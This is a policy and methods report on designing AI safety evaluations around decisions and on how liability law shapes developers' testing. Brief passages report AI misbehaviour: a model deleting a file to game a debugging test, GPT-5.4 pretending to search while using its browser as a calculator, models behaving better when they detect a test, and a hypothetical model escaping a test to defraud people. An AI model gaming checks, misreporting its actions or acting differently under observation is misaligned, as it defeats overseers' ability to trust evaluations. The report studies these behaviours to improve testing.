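Defensive testing may also be less wasteful in AI than in medicine. Doctors learn nothing about other patients from one person's unnecessary chest scan, but other companies and legislators can learn from an uplift trial that a developer runs purely to satisfy its lawyers, if the lawyers let it publish the results.

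## Planning evaluations around decisions

A developer can cut down on uninformative tests without waiting for the law to change, by planning each test around a decision. Before running anything, its evaluation team could work through eight steps:

1. Name the decision that the test is for, who will take it, and when.
2. List the actions that person could realistically take, and mark the one they would take without the test.
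3. Write down which results would lead to which action.
4. Estimate the chance that the result will change the action.
5. Compare the value of the result with the cost of the test, including any delay.
6. Put the tests in an order that lets early results make later tests unnecessary.
7. Set a rule for when to stop collecting data.
8. Decide when to repeat the test and when to retire it.

The first three steps need no arithmetic and should reveal the clearest cases of waste. If the team writes the same action next to every result, it can drop the test or look for another decision the test would inform.

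### From a decision to a threshold

Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs show in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) how naming a decision narrows the choice of tests. In their running example, an authority must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The authority worries that the system could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure.

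The authority cares only about the coming year and its own territory, so if the territory has no nuclear plants, it doesn't need a test about attacking one. It worries mainly about insiders, meaning developers who already work at sites in the territory. Insiders know their own networks, so testing whether the AI system can scout a target from outside is less important. They would need help moving from one computer on the network to the next while still being able to run malicious code, so the authority tests whether the system can give that help. It treats the system as dangerous if, in 10% of attempts, the system can write code that spreads through a network and does damage. It can run the test against the security products the sites use.

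Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be easy to measure, closely linked to the danger, and clear enough that experts who look at the results can agree on whether the model has crossed it. They would much rather argue about the threshold while designing the test than during the final assessment, when everyone knows the score and some people know how a bad one would hurt the company.

A threshold is also useful only if the score measures what the team thinks it measures. Gekker and colleagues mention a debugging test that gave marks for reproducing the contents of a file. The AI system deleted the file, output nothing and scored almost full marks. They recommend listing every kind of answer that would pass, to check that none is easier than the one the designers intended.

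Their example stops before the third step of the procedure. Experts study the results and make an informed decision, so they could still use the same score to justify almost any action. The authority could close that gap by stating that it will allow deployment below 2%, require monitoring between 2% and 10%, and refuse above 10% until new safeguards bring the rate down. Gekker and colleagues also have no experiment showing that their process leads to better decisions, and list this as future work.

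*Evaluation Cards* includes a checklist, based on 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice, that covers the missing step of linking outcomes to actions. The checklist also calls for evaluators to commit to their thresholds and decision rules before the run, state which departures from the plan they will allow, and record the score they expect. The expected score helps with the fourth step, because a team that is almost certain of the score can see that the test is unlikely to change anything.

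Few evaluators publish such commitments. *Evaluation Cards* examined the public documentation of 635 benchmarks and found no links to a plan registered in advance and no statements of whether a benchmark was still in use or out of date. These findings probably overstate the neglect, because the field for a benchmark's current status is new and relies on developers volunteering the information, and a company may keep its plans private.

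*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a written brief for organisations that buy AI tools, to be prepared before they choose any tests. The brief lists the main uncertainties and the decisions ahead, such as whether to continue after a pilot. For each uncertainty, it records whether the model's outputs could settle the question or someone has to watch people use the tool. In the paper's example, managers at a rail company considering an AI hiring tool want to know whether it would save their staff time or create more work, which they can't learn from a benchmark score. An AI developer faces the same limit when it asks whether beginners could use a model to make a weapon.

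Writing these records takes time. *From More to Better*, whose authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Netflix and other technology companies, reports that they agreed such records are valuable but disagreed about how much to require. Some wanted staff to write down a hypothesis before every experiment. Others warned that this produces false precision and careless answers from annoyed colleagues. One compromise is to ask for a few entries and offer something in return, such as software that uses them to calculate the sample size. An evaluation team could also limit the work by writing a page for an uplift trial and a single line for an automated question set.

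### Choosing the tests and their order

The earlier safeguards example shows why the order of tests matters. Standard safeguards lead to a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous, strong safeguards always lead to a loss of 8, and the developer starts with a 20% estimate of danger. Out of 100 such models, the good test flags 34 and clears 66. Suppose the developer can follow it with a trial that adds a loss of 2 and is right 95% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous, with errors independent of the first test's.

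| | After a worrying first result | After a reassuring first result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 53% | 3% |
| Best safeguards without the trial | Strong | Standard |
| Chance that the trial changes the choice | 47% | 8% |
| Value of the trial | 1.14 | 2.26 |
| Value minus cost | −0.86 | 0.26 |

The developer should run the trial only after a reassuring result, because one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. This holds even though the trial is far more likely to change the developer's choice after a worrying result.

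After a worrying result, the developer already plans to use strong safeguards, so the trial can only help by saving the cost of unnecessary safeguards on safe models. Of the 34 flagged models, 16 are safe, and the trial would correctly clear an average of 15.2 of them, saving 8 each. It would also wrongly clear an average of 0.9 of the 18 dangerous ones, at an extra loss of 92 each. The net saving is 38.8, or 1.14 per flagged model.

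The developer plans to use standard safeguards on the 66 models that had reassuring results, but two of them are dangerous. On average, the trial would catch 1.9 of the dangerous models, saving 92 each, and would lead the developer to put strong safeguards on 3.2 safe ones, costing 8 each. The net saving is 149.2, or 2.26 for each of the 66 models.

Running both tests on every model would be a poor use of money. The trial would add an average of 1.88 to the value of the first test, which is less than the trial costs. The first test would also become useless, because the trial is accurate enough that the developer would act on its result whatever the first test showed.

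Running the trial only after a reassuring result on the first test gives an expected loss of 4.55 per model, including the cost of the trial, compared with 4.72 for the first test alone and 4.84 for the trial alone. The 4.55 and 4.72 figures leave out the cost of the first test. If that cost is more than about 0.29, the developer would do better to skip the first test and run the trial on every model. The first stage therefore has to be much cheaper than the second, as when an automated question set precedes an uplift trial.

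The result is also sensitive to the assumed losses:

| Assumption changed | Value after a worrying result | Value after a reassuring result | When to run the trial at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 2.26 | After a reassuring result |
| Strong safeguards cost 5 | 0 | 2.49 | After a reassuring result |
| Strong safeguards cost 10 | 2.09 | 2.11 | After either result |
| Strong safeguards cost 12 | 3.04 | 1.95 | After a worrying result |
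| A dangerous model causes a loss of 90 | 1.41 | 1.97 | Never |
| A dangerous model causes a loss of 50 | 2.46 | 0.82 | After a worrying result |

Raising the cost of strong safeguards from 8 to 12 reverses the advice, because avoiding unnecessary safeguards becomes more valuable. Lowering the loss from a dangerous model by a tenth rules out the trial altogether. Nobody knows that loss to within a tenth, so a developer shouldn't treat a net value of 0.26 as a firm reason to run an evaluation. The calculation is more useful when the answer stays the same across all plausible assumptions, and it also shows which assumption the team should argue about.

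The trial's value also depends on its errors being independent of the first test's, and the dangerous models that got past the first test may be unusually hard to detect. If the trial caught only 80% of them, its value after a reassuring result would fall to 1.84, and it would no longer be worth running.

Delay also lowers a trial's value. Suppose the developer launches after the first test, harm builds up evenly over the model's life, and the developer can still change the safeguards when the trial ends. The trial is worth its cost only if it finishes within about the first 11% of the model's life. For a model used for six months, that is about three weeks, which is far too short for many trials with human subjects.

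When several tests share a fixed budget, the team also has to decide how much to spend on each. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, study this for a company that wants to keep a human and an AI working together only if the pair does better than either would alone. Both comparisons have to come out in the pair's favour, so more evidence on the easy one doesn't help. The number of tasks needed to settle a comparison grows with

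$$\frac{\text{variance of the measurements}}{(\text{distance from the threshold})^2}$$

Halving the distance from the threshold therefore quadruples the work. The method runs a small pilot to estimate these quantities, then puts more of the budget into whichever comparison is harder to settle. Within each comparison, it favours tasks that take few resources to repeat and whose outcomes are hard to predict. In a partly simulated study using real chest X-ray readings, the method estimated the harder comparison more accurately than the alternatives did at every budget too small to repeat every task. It can do worse than a simpler method when the two comparisons are about equally hard.

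A release that depends on passing several safety thresholds has the same structure. If a model is far below the threshold for biological risk and close to the one for cyber risk, another week of testing is probably better spent on cyber risk.

### When to stop, repeat or retire a test

Evaluation teams often fix the number of trials in advance and run them all, even when the answer is clear much earlier. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, explains that testing in stages concentrates effort where it can still change the result. *Knowing When to Stop* presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once its estimate of the score is precise enough. In nine experiments with about 2,000 planned trials each, the software would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials. Scores from the shortened tests differed from those of the full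 tests by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Stopping early is riskiest when a model nearly always fails, because even one success in a hundred attempts at a dangerous task can matter. If the measured success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies its uncertainty estimate by five, so testing continues for longer. None of the nine experiments had a rate that low, so a team testing for rare dangerous abilities should expect smaller savings.

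A score may be more precise than the decision requires. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 independent attempts on a test like the one in Gekker and colleagues' example, where the threshold is 10%. Its true success rate is very likely between 29% and 51%, so the team already knows the model is over the threshold. Narrowing the estimate to within 2.5 percentage points, the precision used in the nine experiments, would take about 1,800 attempts and would not change what the team does.

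If the model's true rate were 11%, the team might need more than 4,000 attempts to be confident that the rate was over 10%. The team should then ask how much a mistake would matter. If it put the threshold where the two actions are about equally good, choosing the wrong one for a model so close to the threshold makes little difference.

A team that watches results come in can't rely on an ordinary confidence interval to decide when to stop. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the interval's guarantee holds only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. A team that keeps checking has many chances to stop on a lucky streak. It can instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops.

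Products also change after launch, so the team needs to decide how often to test again. Zhang and Esposito derive an approximate answer for an AI agent whose reliability drifts over time. If *h* is the number of weeks between tests, the best interval is roughly

$$h \approx \sqrt{\frac{2c}{kq}}$$

Here *c* is the cost of a batch of tests and *q* is the drift rate, the variance of the agent's unpredictable movement in a week. The weight *k* converts a squared error in the company's estimate of reliability into a weekly loss. Testing every *h* weeks costs *c/h* a week, while the errors that build up between tests cost an average of *kqh/2* a week. The formula gives the interval at which these two costs are equal and their sum is lowest.

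For the interviewing agent in their study, reliability moved by about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week for reasons that the firm's change log didn't explain, so *q* is about 0.0074. Zhang and Esposito didn't calculate an interval because they observed neither the cost of a batch nor the weight on errors, so both have to be assumed here. If a batch costs $3,600 and misjudging the agent by one standard deviation costs $10,000 a week, then

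$$h \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 3{,}600}{10{,}000 \times 0.0074}} \approx 10 \text{ weeks}$$

The firm actually tested about once a fortnight. At the same assumed cost per batch, that interval would be best only if a one-standard-deviation error cost about $240,000 a week. Because of the square root, large changes in the assumptions change the best interval only moderately, so a batch that costs four times as much only doubles it.

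The formula holds if reliability drifts randomly at a steady rate, losses grow with the square of the error, and the company can adjust its repairs freely. Each batch must also be large enough that its sampling error is small compared with the drift between tests. The interviewing agent fits some of these conditions poorly, since most of the measured change in its reliability came in a few sudden steps. The drift rate is also so uncertain that the formula could give anything from 5 to 21 weeks. The formula is therefore best used as a rough check on a schedule.

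The team doesn't need a formula for known changes, because it can test after each one. For a large AI developer, these include a new safety classifier or a new tool for the model. A model whose weights stay fixed doesn't change on its own, but people keep finding new jailbreaks, so tests of its safeguards go out of date faster than tests of what it knows.

A test can also stop being worth repeating. Gekker and colleagues advise designers to estimate a test suite's "expected shelf life" and plan for its upkeep. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) similarly recommends writing rules at the design stage for revising or retiring a benchmark. The sign to watch for is that differences between models have become smaller than the measurement error.

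A test's popularity is a poor reason to keep using it. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) scores benchmarks on how well they separate models and resist saturation, and on how much influence they have. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, kept some influence after models had largely saturated them.

For a safety decision, however, a test doesn't have to rank models. Recent models might all pass a test that costs little to run and checks for some serious failure. The test couldn't rank them, but a single bad result could still stop a launch. The team should keep such a test as long as a failure remains plausible. It can retire a hacking test on which every new model scores very high if the developer now applies the same cyber safeguards whatever the score.

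### Making each result more useful

A developer can save a lot of effort by testing only what is likely to have changed since a similar earlier model, as Anthropic did when it skipped the most expensive tests for Sonnet 5. *From More to Better* describes finding the changes by running the old and new models on the same live inputs while showing users only the old model's answers.

Using the same inputs also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old model fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails on 40, because it fixes 15 of the old failures and introduces five new ones. The difference is 10 failures, with a standard error of about 4.5. If the developer had given each model its own random set of 1,000 prompts, the standard error would have been about 9, and the same difference could easily have been chance.

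OpenAI has used past conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and other AI models counted the known kinds. After the release, the researchers checked the forecasts by applying the same counting method to real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

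Among the 13 types of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 (92%). Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in seven (54%). Across 60 forecasts of actual rates, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

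The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The simulation predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering may reduce.

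For GPT-5.4, a far simpler forecast, that each misbehaviour would remain as common as it had been with the previous model, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 misbehaviours but no more accurate on average. It was closer for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed substantially and for only three of the other nine.

This supports testing only what has changed, but a developer doesn't know in advance what has. A reasonable compromise is to use the simulation to find likely changes. If it predicts a rate close to the old one, the developer can keep the old estimate and spend its time elsewhere. If it predicts a large change, the developer can run a specialised test of that behaviour.

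Forecast rates also make decision rules easier to write. A misbehaviour that occurs in two of every 100,000 replies would occur about 2,000 times in 100 million replies, and the team can decide beforehand how it would respond to 2,000 cases and to 20,000. With a forecast accurate to within a factor of five, the team can often distinguish between those two. Such a forecast wouldn't help much if the action depended on whether the rate had risen by half.

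Another advantage is that models rarely recognise the simulation as a test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge transcripts, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations, about 5.1% of those from the simulation, and 5.4% of those from real use. A model that detects a test may behave better than it normally would, so results from the simulation are easier to apply to real use.

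Outsiders can use the method too, though less accurately. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

The simulation can't replace tests for rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with a new ability, so a developer still needs uplift trials and red-teaming for the most serious risks.

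### Checking the plan

A developer that sets its own thresholds can put them where it already expects its model to pass. One remedy is to set them before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this to stop researchers from adjusting an analysis until it gives the result they want. It registered its data, settings and thresholds on March 25, 2026, then applied them to six models that came out later.

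An AI developer knows much more than outsiders do about its next model, so it would have to commit to its plan before training begins. It could give a dated copy to an outside evaluator. If the plan is too sensitive to share, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that would expose any later edit. The evaluator could also write new tasks of the same kind as the official ones. If the model's scores on the two sets differed greatly, the official tasks would need a closer look.

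Thresholds can also become outdated, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its prespecified tests in 2024. But a developer can commit to a threshold for one release without keeping it forever. It could allow changes as long as staff explain them in writing before they see the new model's score, and report the first result under both the old and new thresholds. Outsiders would then notice if the changes nearly always turned a fail into a pass.

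The probabilities in a plan are guesses, and the two-stage example shows how much can depend on them. Some are easy to check over time. Suppose a team gives each of 40 tests a 10% chance of changing the action. About four should change it. If none does, the team was probably too optimistic, because that would happen only about 1.5% of the time if the estimates were right and the tests were independent. The check works only if the team wrote down before each test what it would do without it, since people easily persuade themselves afterwards that a result influenced them.

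Nobody can check the estimated loss from a disaster in this way. The team can instead report how large the loss would have to be for the test to be worthwhile. In the two-stage example, the trial after a reassuring result is worth running if a dangerous model would cause a loss of at least 91. Critics can then debate whether the real loss would reach that threshold without agreeing on an exact number.

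The procedure also lets a developer justify skipping a test it fears by declaring the result irrelevant to any decision. Outsiders already have trouble interpreting omissions. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a company may leave a benchmark out of its reports because models have saturated it, because of its cost, or for strategic reasons. A developer may also undervalue a test if it counts only its own losses, so it should repeat the calculation including everyone's losses.

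A random audit would make it harder to hide an unwelcome test. *From More to Better* recommends that companies using AI models to screen ideas also try a random sample of the ideas those models reject. An AI developer could likewise list the tests it decided to skip, with its reasons, and let an outside evaluator choose some at random to run. If four of 20 skipped tests would have changed a decision, a random sample of five would include at least one of them 72% of the time. The list would have to include every test that staff seriously proposed, and the evaluator would need to be able to ask them whether anything was missing.

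A plan that ties every test to a decision would rule out the open-ended exploration that finds unexpected problems. Companies that run many experiments already make room for this exploration. Netflix, for example, runs some experiments only to learn from them and won't launch the tested version whatever the result. An AI developer could reserve a fixed share of its testing time for people to explore a new model without having to predict what they will find.

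The team should also check whether exploration is useful. Every six months or so, it could count how many of its explorers' findings led to a new safeguard, a new regular test or a change in training, and compare that with the results of the same number of hours of standard testing. It should tolerate a low count, since one serious discovery could be worth years of uneventful exploration. But if the explorers keep running the same prompts and finding nothing new, the team should change their methods or bring in different people.

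## Liability rules that could reduce testing for the record

Even when a developer plans each test around a decision, its lawyers may want to keep a test that its engineers want to drop, because the record could help in court. Better planning can't remove that incentive, but legislators and courts could by changing who pays for harm or what a company gains from its records.

A good rule would discourage tests that inform no decision, encourage tests that do, and give developers no reason to avoid a test for fear of the result. Most proposals help with one of these goals but risk undermining another. The effects in this table are predictions based on incentives, since nobody appears to have measured how any of these rules changes AI testing.

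| Rule | Tests that inform nothing | Tests that inform a decision | Tests avoided for fear of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Fewer | About the right number, if the developer can pay for the harm | Fewer, unless juries can still punish a bad result |
| Shield for publishing documents | As many as the documents need | Fewer | More |
| Protection for meeting an outside standard | Whatever the standard contains | Depends on how fast the standard changes | Fewer among the tests on the list |
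| Keeping test results out of court | More if the developer can still show its good results, fewer if it can't | More | Fewer |
| Duty to respond to findings | Fewer | More useful | More, unless outsiders also test |
| Lighter duties for similar models | Fewer | Slightly fewer | Little change |

### Strict liability and the incentive to learn

Under strict liability, a developer is liable for harm its system causes no matter how carefully it tested the system, so a record of passed tests is not a defense. The developer then has reason to run a test only if the test helps prevent harm or the result is useful for research or marketing.

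*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines when the law gives a company the right incentive to find out how dangerous its activity is. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, summarise Shavell's finding that under strict liability, companies gather as much information as is best for society and then take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on details such as whether a court considers only a company's precautions or also whether it informed itself. In a related 1992 paper, Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence can lead companies to spend too much on information, because a company that takes exactly the care the law requires escapes liability.

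Suppose one new model in five is severely dangerous and the rest are mildly dangerous. Standard safeguards cost nothing and leave expected harm of 30 from a severe model and 10 from a mild one. Strong safeguards cost 8 and reduce the harm to 12 and 4. Severe models should get strong safeguards, for a total cost (safeguards plus expected harm) of 20 instead of 30, and mild ones should get standard safeguards, for a total of 10 instead of 12. If nobody can tell the models apart, the best choice is strong safeguards for all of them, at an average total cost of 13.6. A perfect test would lower this to 12, so it is worth 1.6 to society.

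What the test is worth to the developer depends on how courts assign blame:

| How courts decide | Value of the perfect test to the developer | Value of a test that informs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 1.6 | 0 |
| Negligence, with safeguards judged by the model's actual danger | 4.4 | 0 |
| Negligence, with strong safeguards expected on every model | 0 | 0 |
| Negligence, with strong safeguards and the industry's usual test expected | 0, once the developer has run the usual test | 5.6, if it is the usual test |

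Under strict liability, the developer makes the right choice because it bears every cost that society does. If courts instead judge safeguards by the model's actual danger, a developer that hasn't tested its model chooses standard safeguards and pays damages of 30 one time in five, an average of 6. After a perfect test, it puts strong safeguards on severe models only, at an average cost of 1.6, and never pays damages. It would therefore pay 3 for a test worth 1.6 to society. Kaplow and Shavell described this kind of excess. It differs from defensive testing because the test informs a decision.

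If courts expect strong safeguards on every model, a developer has nothing to learn from testing and won't pay for even a very good test. Defensive testing appears when courts also expect the industry's usual test, whether or not that test informs decisions. A developer that skipped it would be liable for the harm that strong safeguards fail to prevent, which averages 5.6. Running the test would remove that liability.

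A negligence rule could work as well as strict liability if courts expected a test only when it was worth its cost. But defensive testing helps developers only because judges and juries find it hard to tell which tests meet that standard.

### Where strict liability falls short

Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, points out that a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, or may never be sued. Both possibilities weaken the incentive to test, as with the developer in the earlier example that bore only a quarter of the harm. Under strict liability, the injured person must also still prove what caused the injury. Strict liability would therefore be most effective against everyday harms with a clear record, such as those from the chatbot's bathroom advice, and least effective against catastrophes.

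Insurance can further weaken the incentive to test. An insured developer that never tests its models can pay a premium based on the average risk. In the example with severe and mild models, its safeguards and premium would cost a predictable 13.6. If it tests, it will pay either 20 or 10, with an average of 12. A cautious company might prefer to avoid this uncertainty, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle call "classification risk", even if the test were free. They show that insurance can give information a negative value for the company under both strict liability and negligence.

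The paper's model concerns people who dislike financial risk, and a rich AI company should mind that risk less. An insurer could also refuse to cover an untested AI system, which would remove the company's option of staying ignorant. But the insurer would then have to judge which tests are worth requiring, and might choose the ones that are easiest to check.

Punitive damages, which juries award to punish a company on top of compensating the victim, would also be a problem. In the earlier lawsuit example, a bad result followed by an unchanged launch raised the developer's expected legal costs from 6 to 19. Under strict liability the developer would always lose, so those costs would be 10 with or without a test. If juries could still double the award after a bad result, that result would raise the costs to 20, while a clean one would no longer reduce them.

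Legislators could let juries punish a company as severely for deliberately not testing for dangers as for ignoring those it found. This seems better than abolishing punitive damages, which would leave a company that knowingly launched a dangerous model paying no more than an unlucky one. Juries would need some way to tell deliberate ignorance from an honest decision to skip a poor test, such as a note written at the time giving the reason.

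Some people reject strict liability for more basic reasons. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI developers with telephone and electricity companies, which generally don't pay when a customer uses their service to commit a crime. He argues that almost every human activity depends on intelligence, so a company that sells it could be liable for nearly anything its customers do. He adds that only about half of the money paid out in such lawsuits reaches the victims.

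Ball objects to liability for misuse by customers, but he accepts that a developer could, and probably should, be liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. That scenario resembles what OpenAI's agent did to Hugging Face. Strict liability for such accidents would make realistic agent tests more expensive, but it would also give developers a strong reason to build better test environments. Without it, society would bear the cost of the accidents.

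A Rhode Island bill fell between negligence and strict liability. As AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains, it would have made developers pay for injuries to people who were not using the model, if a human acting the same way would have been negligent or at fault for intentional harm. A court would judge the model's conduct, so the developer's test records would be largely irrelevant. The commentary opposes relying on lawsuits at this stage, because judges may lack the technical knowledge and society has not yet settled what it expects of AI.

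### A product liability bill that keeps the record relevant

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, wrote the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* as a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

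An injured person would still have to show that the model was defective under existing product law, which in practice depends mostly on what was reasonable, so this is not pure strict liability. To decide whether the model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the developer's testing before release was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence". The bill lists tests of dangerous abilities, red-teaming by people with enough time and access, tests in each high-risk field where people are likely to use the model, and new tests after a material change. A developer could therefore still benefit from having extensive records of its testing.

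The bill does make testing done only for the record less useful as a defense. Meeting an industry standard would not be enough by itself to defeat a claim. Courts would also consider whether the developer had kept records of any decision to release a model despite risks it had identified, so a claimant could compare what the tests found with what the developer did.

Developers would have to keep their test results for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer. Developers would therefore take a legal risk by losing a bad result or not recording it. A developer could still decline to run a revealing test, but the claimant could then argue that its testing was inadequate.

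The bill would discourage useless tests more if it also required courts to consider what the developer would have done after a bad result. Under the current draft, a developer could satisfy several items on the list with broad, rigorous and independent tests that had no bearing on the release.

### A shield in exchange for published documents

Illinois considered the opposite approach in 2026. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention.

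To qualify for the liability shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on each new model. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests and thresholds and include "an illustrative summary of the potential actions" the developer might take if a model reached a threshold. The bill set no minimum tests and no score that would stop a release. Developers could redact both documents to protect trade secrets or security. A developer could also qualify with a similar protocol and either a commitment to the European safety requirements or an agreement to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

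A developer that thought it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $1 billion would value this shield at $1 million. A test that filled a gap in the protocol would help the developer qualify for the shield even if the test informed no decision. Once the developer had qualified, further tests would add no legal protection. The shield would also make informative tests less valuable to the developer, because it would no longer be liable for the largest harms those tests might prevent.

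The exception for reckless conduct could make this worse. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and the clearest proof would be that a developer saw an alarming test result and launched without changing anything. A developer that had never run the test would be harder to prove reckless. The bill could therefore have rewarded companies for writing a general protocol and leaving the most revealing tests out of it.

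OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a notable change for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework.

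The shield began at $1 billion, and the largest developers could pay for an accident of that size. A defender could reasonably argue that damages do little to deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company, so the public would give up little by waiving them in those cases in return for more openness. But California already required similar documents, so the public would have received less in return than the bill's text suggests.

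Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported another Illinois bill that would have required published safety plans and made developers liable for certain injuries to children. Two law professors who spoke to Munis also criticized the bill. Anat Lior said that liability for very dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on a company's state of mind, and that intent would be hard to prove where AI was involved. Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

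*SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22 without a vote in the full Senate. Illinois instead passed the act that requires outside audits from 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce that act, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so it gives injured people no new right to sue.

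Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the government should not give developers "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). He argued that holding AI's creators liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety.

The requests on record that month were narrower than Bessent's description. In his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain kinds of safety conversations. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes companies seeking exemptions from antitrust law so they could agree to limit AI development. An antitrust exemption would let competitors coordinate but would not change their liability for injuries their models cause. OpenAI's support for SB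 3444 did concern injuries, but that was months earlier and in one state.

*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), a Fortune report, says Bessent held to his position that the government will not absolve developers of responsibility and that they can slow down whenever they want to. The administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents define how careful developers must be or who pays for damage by a rogue agent. Refusing a shield leaves developers open to lawsuits under an unsettled negligence standard, and that uncertainty makes a record of testing valuable.

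In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would strengthen whatever incentives the rules already create. If the draft kept a negligence standard, developers might take more care and also produce more paperwork.

### Protection for meeting an outside standard

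Ball would require developers to satisfy an independent body before they received any protection. Under his proposal, a government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and participating developers would face an audit every year.

In return, a certified developer would get a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. It would cover lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing the developer's models. It would not protect a developer whose internal model escaped and did damage, or one that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

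Certifying developers against a fixed list of tests could end a testing race, but it would make any useless test on the list harder to drop. In the earlier example, two developers each added a worthless test to look more careful than the other. If a certificate protected both of them, neither would gain by adding more tests. But if the certifier's list included the worthless test, both would have to keep running it or risk losing their protection.

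Ball's answer is competition among certifiers, who could try different methods, including tests that AI systems write automatically. Developers could move to a certifier with a better list of tests. This gives certifiers a reason to drop useless tests, but also to drop useful ones that are expensive or embarrassing.

To prevent that, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Ball admits this is a blunt instrument. It would deter lax certification only if developers believed the commission would remove protection from companies that had done nothing wrong.

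The American audit regulator eventually rewrote a standard that companies blamed for unnecessary testing, so bad testing requirements can be revised. Certifiers of AI developers could make revision routine by giving each required test an expiry date and renewing it only if at least one developer could name a plausible result that would change what that developer does.

Weaker protection than a full safe harbour might better discourage useless tests. Ball suggests a rebuttable presumption as an alternative, either for all claims or only for larger disasters. Under such a presumption, a court assumes something, such as reasonable care, until the other side disproves it. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, gave this kind of presumption to developers that followed its requirements, although the act concerned discrimination by automated systems and only the attorney general could enforce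 it.

Under a presumption, an injured person could still try to show that the developer's tests could not have changed the release. A full safe harbour would usually end the case before anyone examined that question. But unless claimants had access to the test plans and money for experts to interpret them, the presumption would protect developers who tested badly as much as those who tested well.

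In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that granting a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest where a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not plausibly prevent. Ball and Weil, who disagree sharply about liability, are both co-authors, though co-authorship did not commit them to every claim in the paper.

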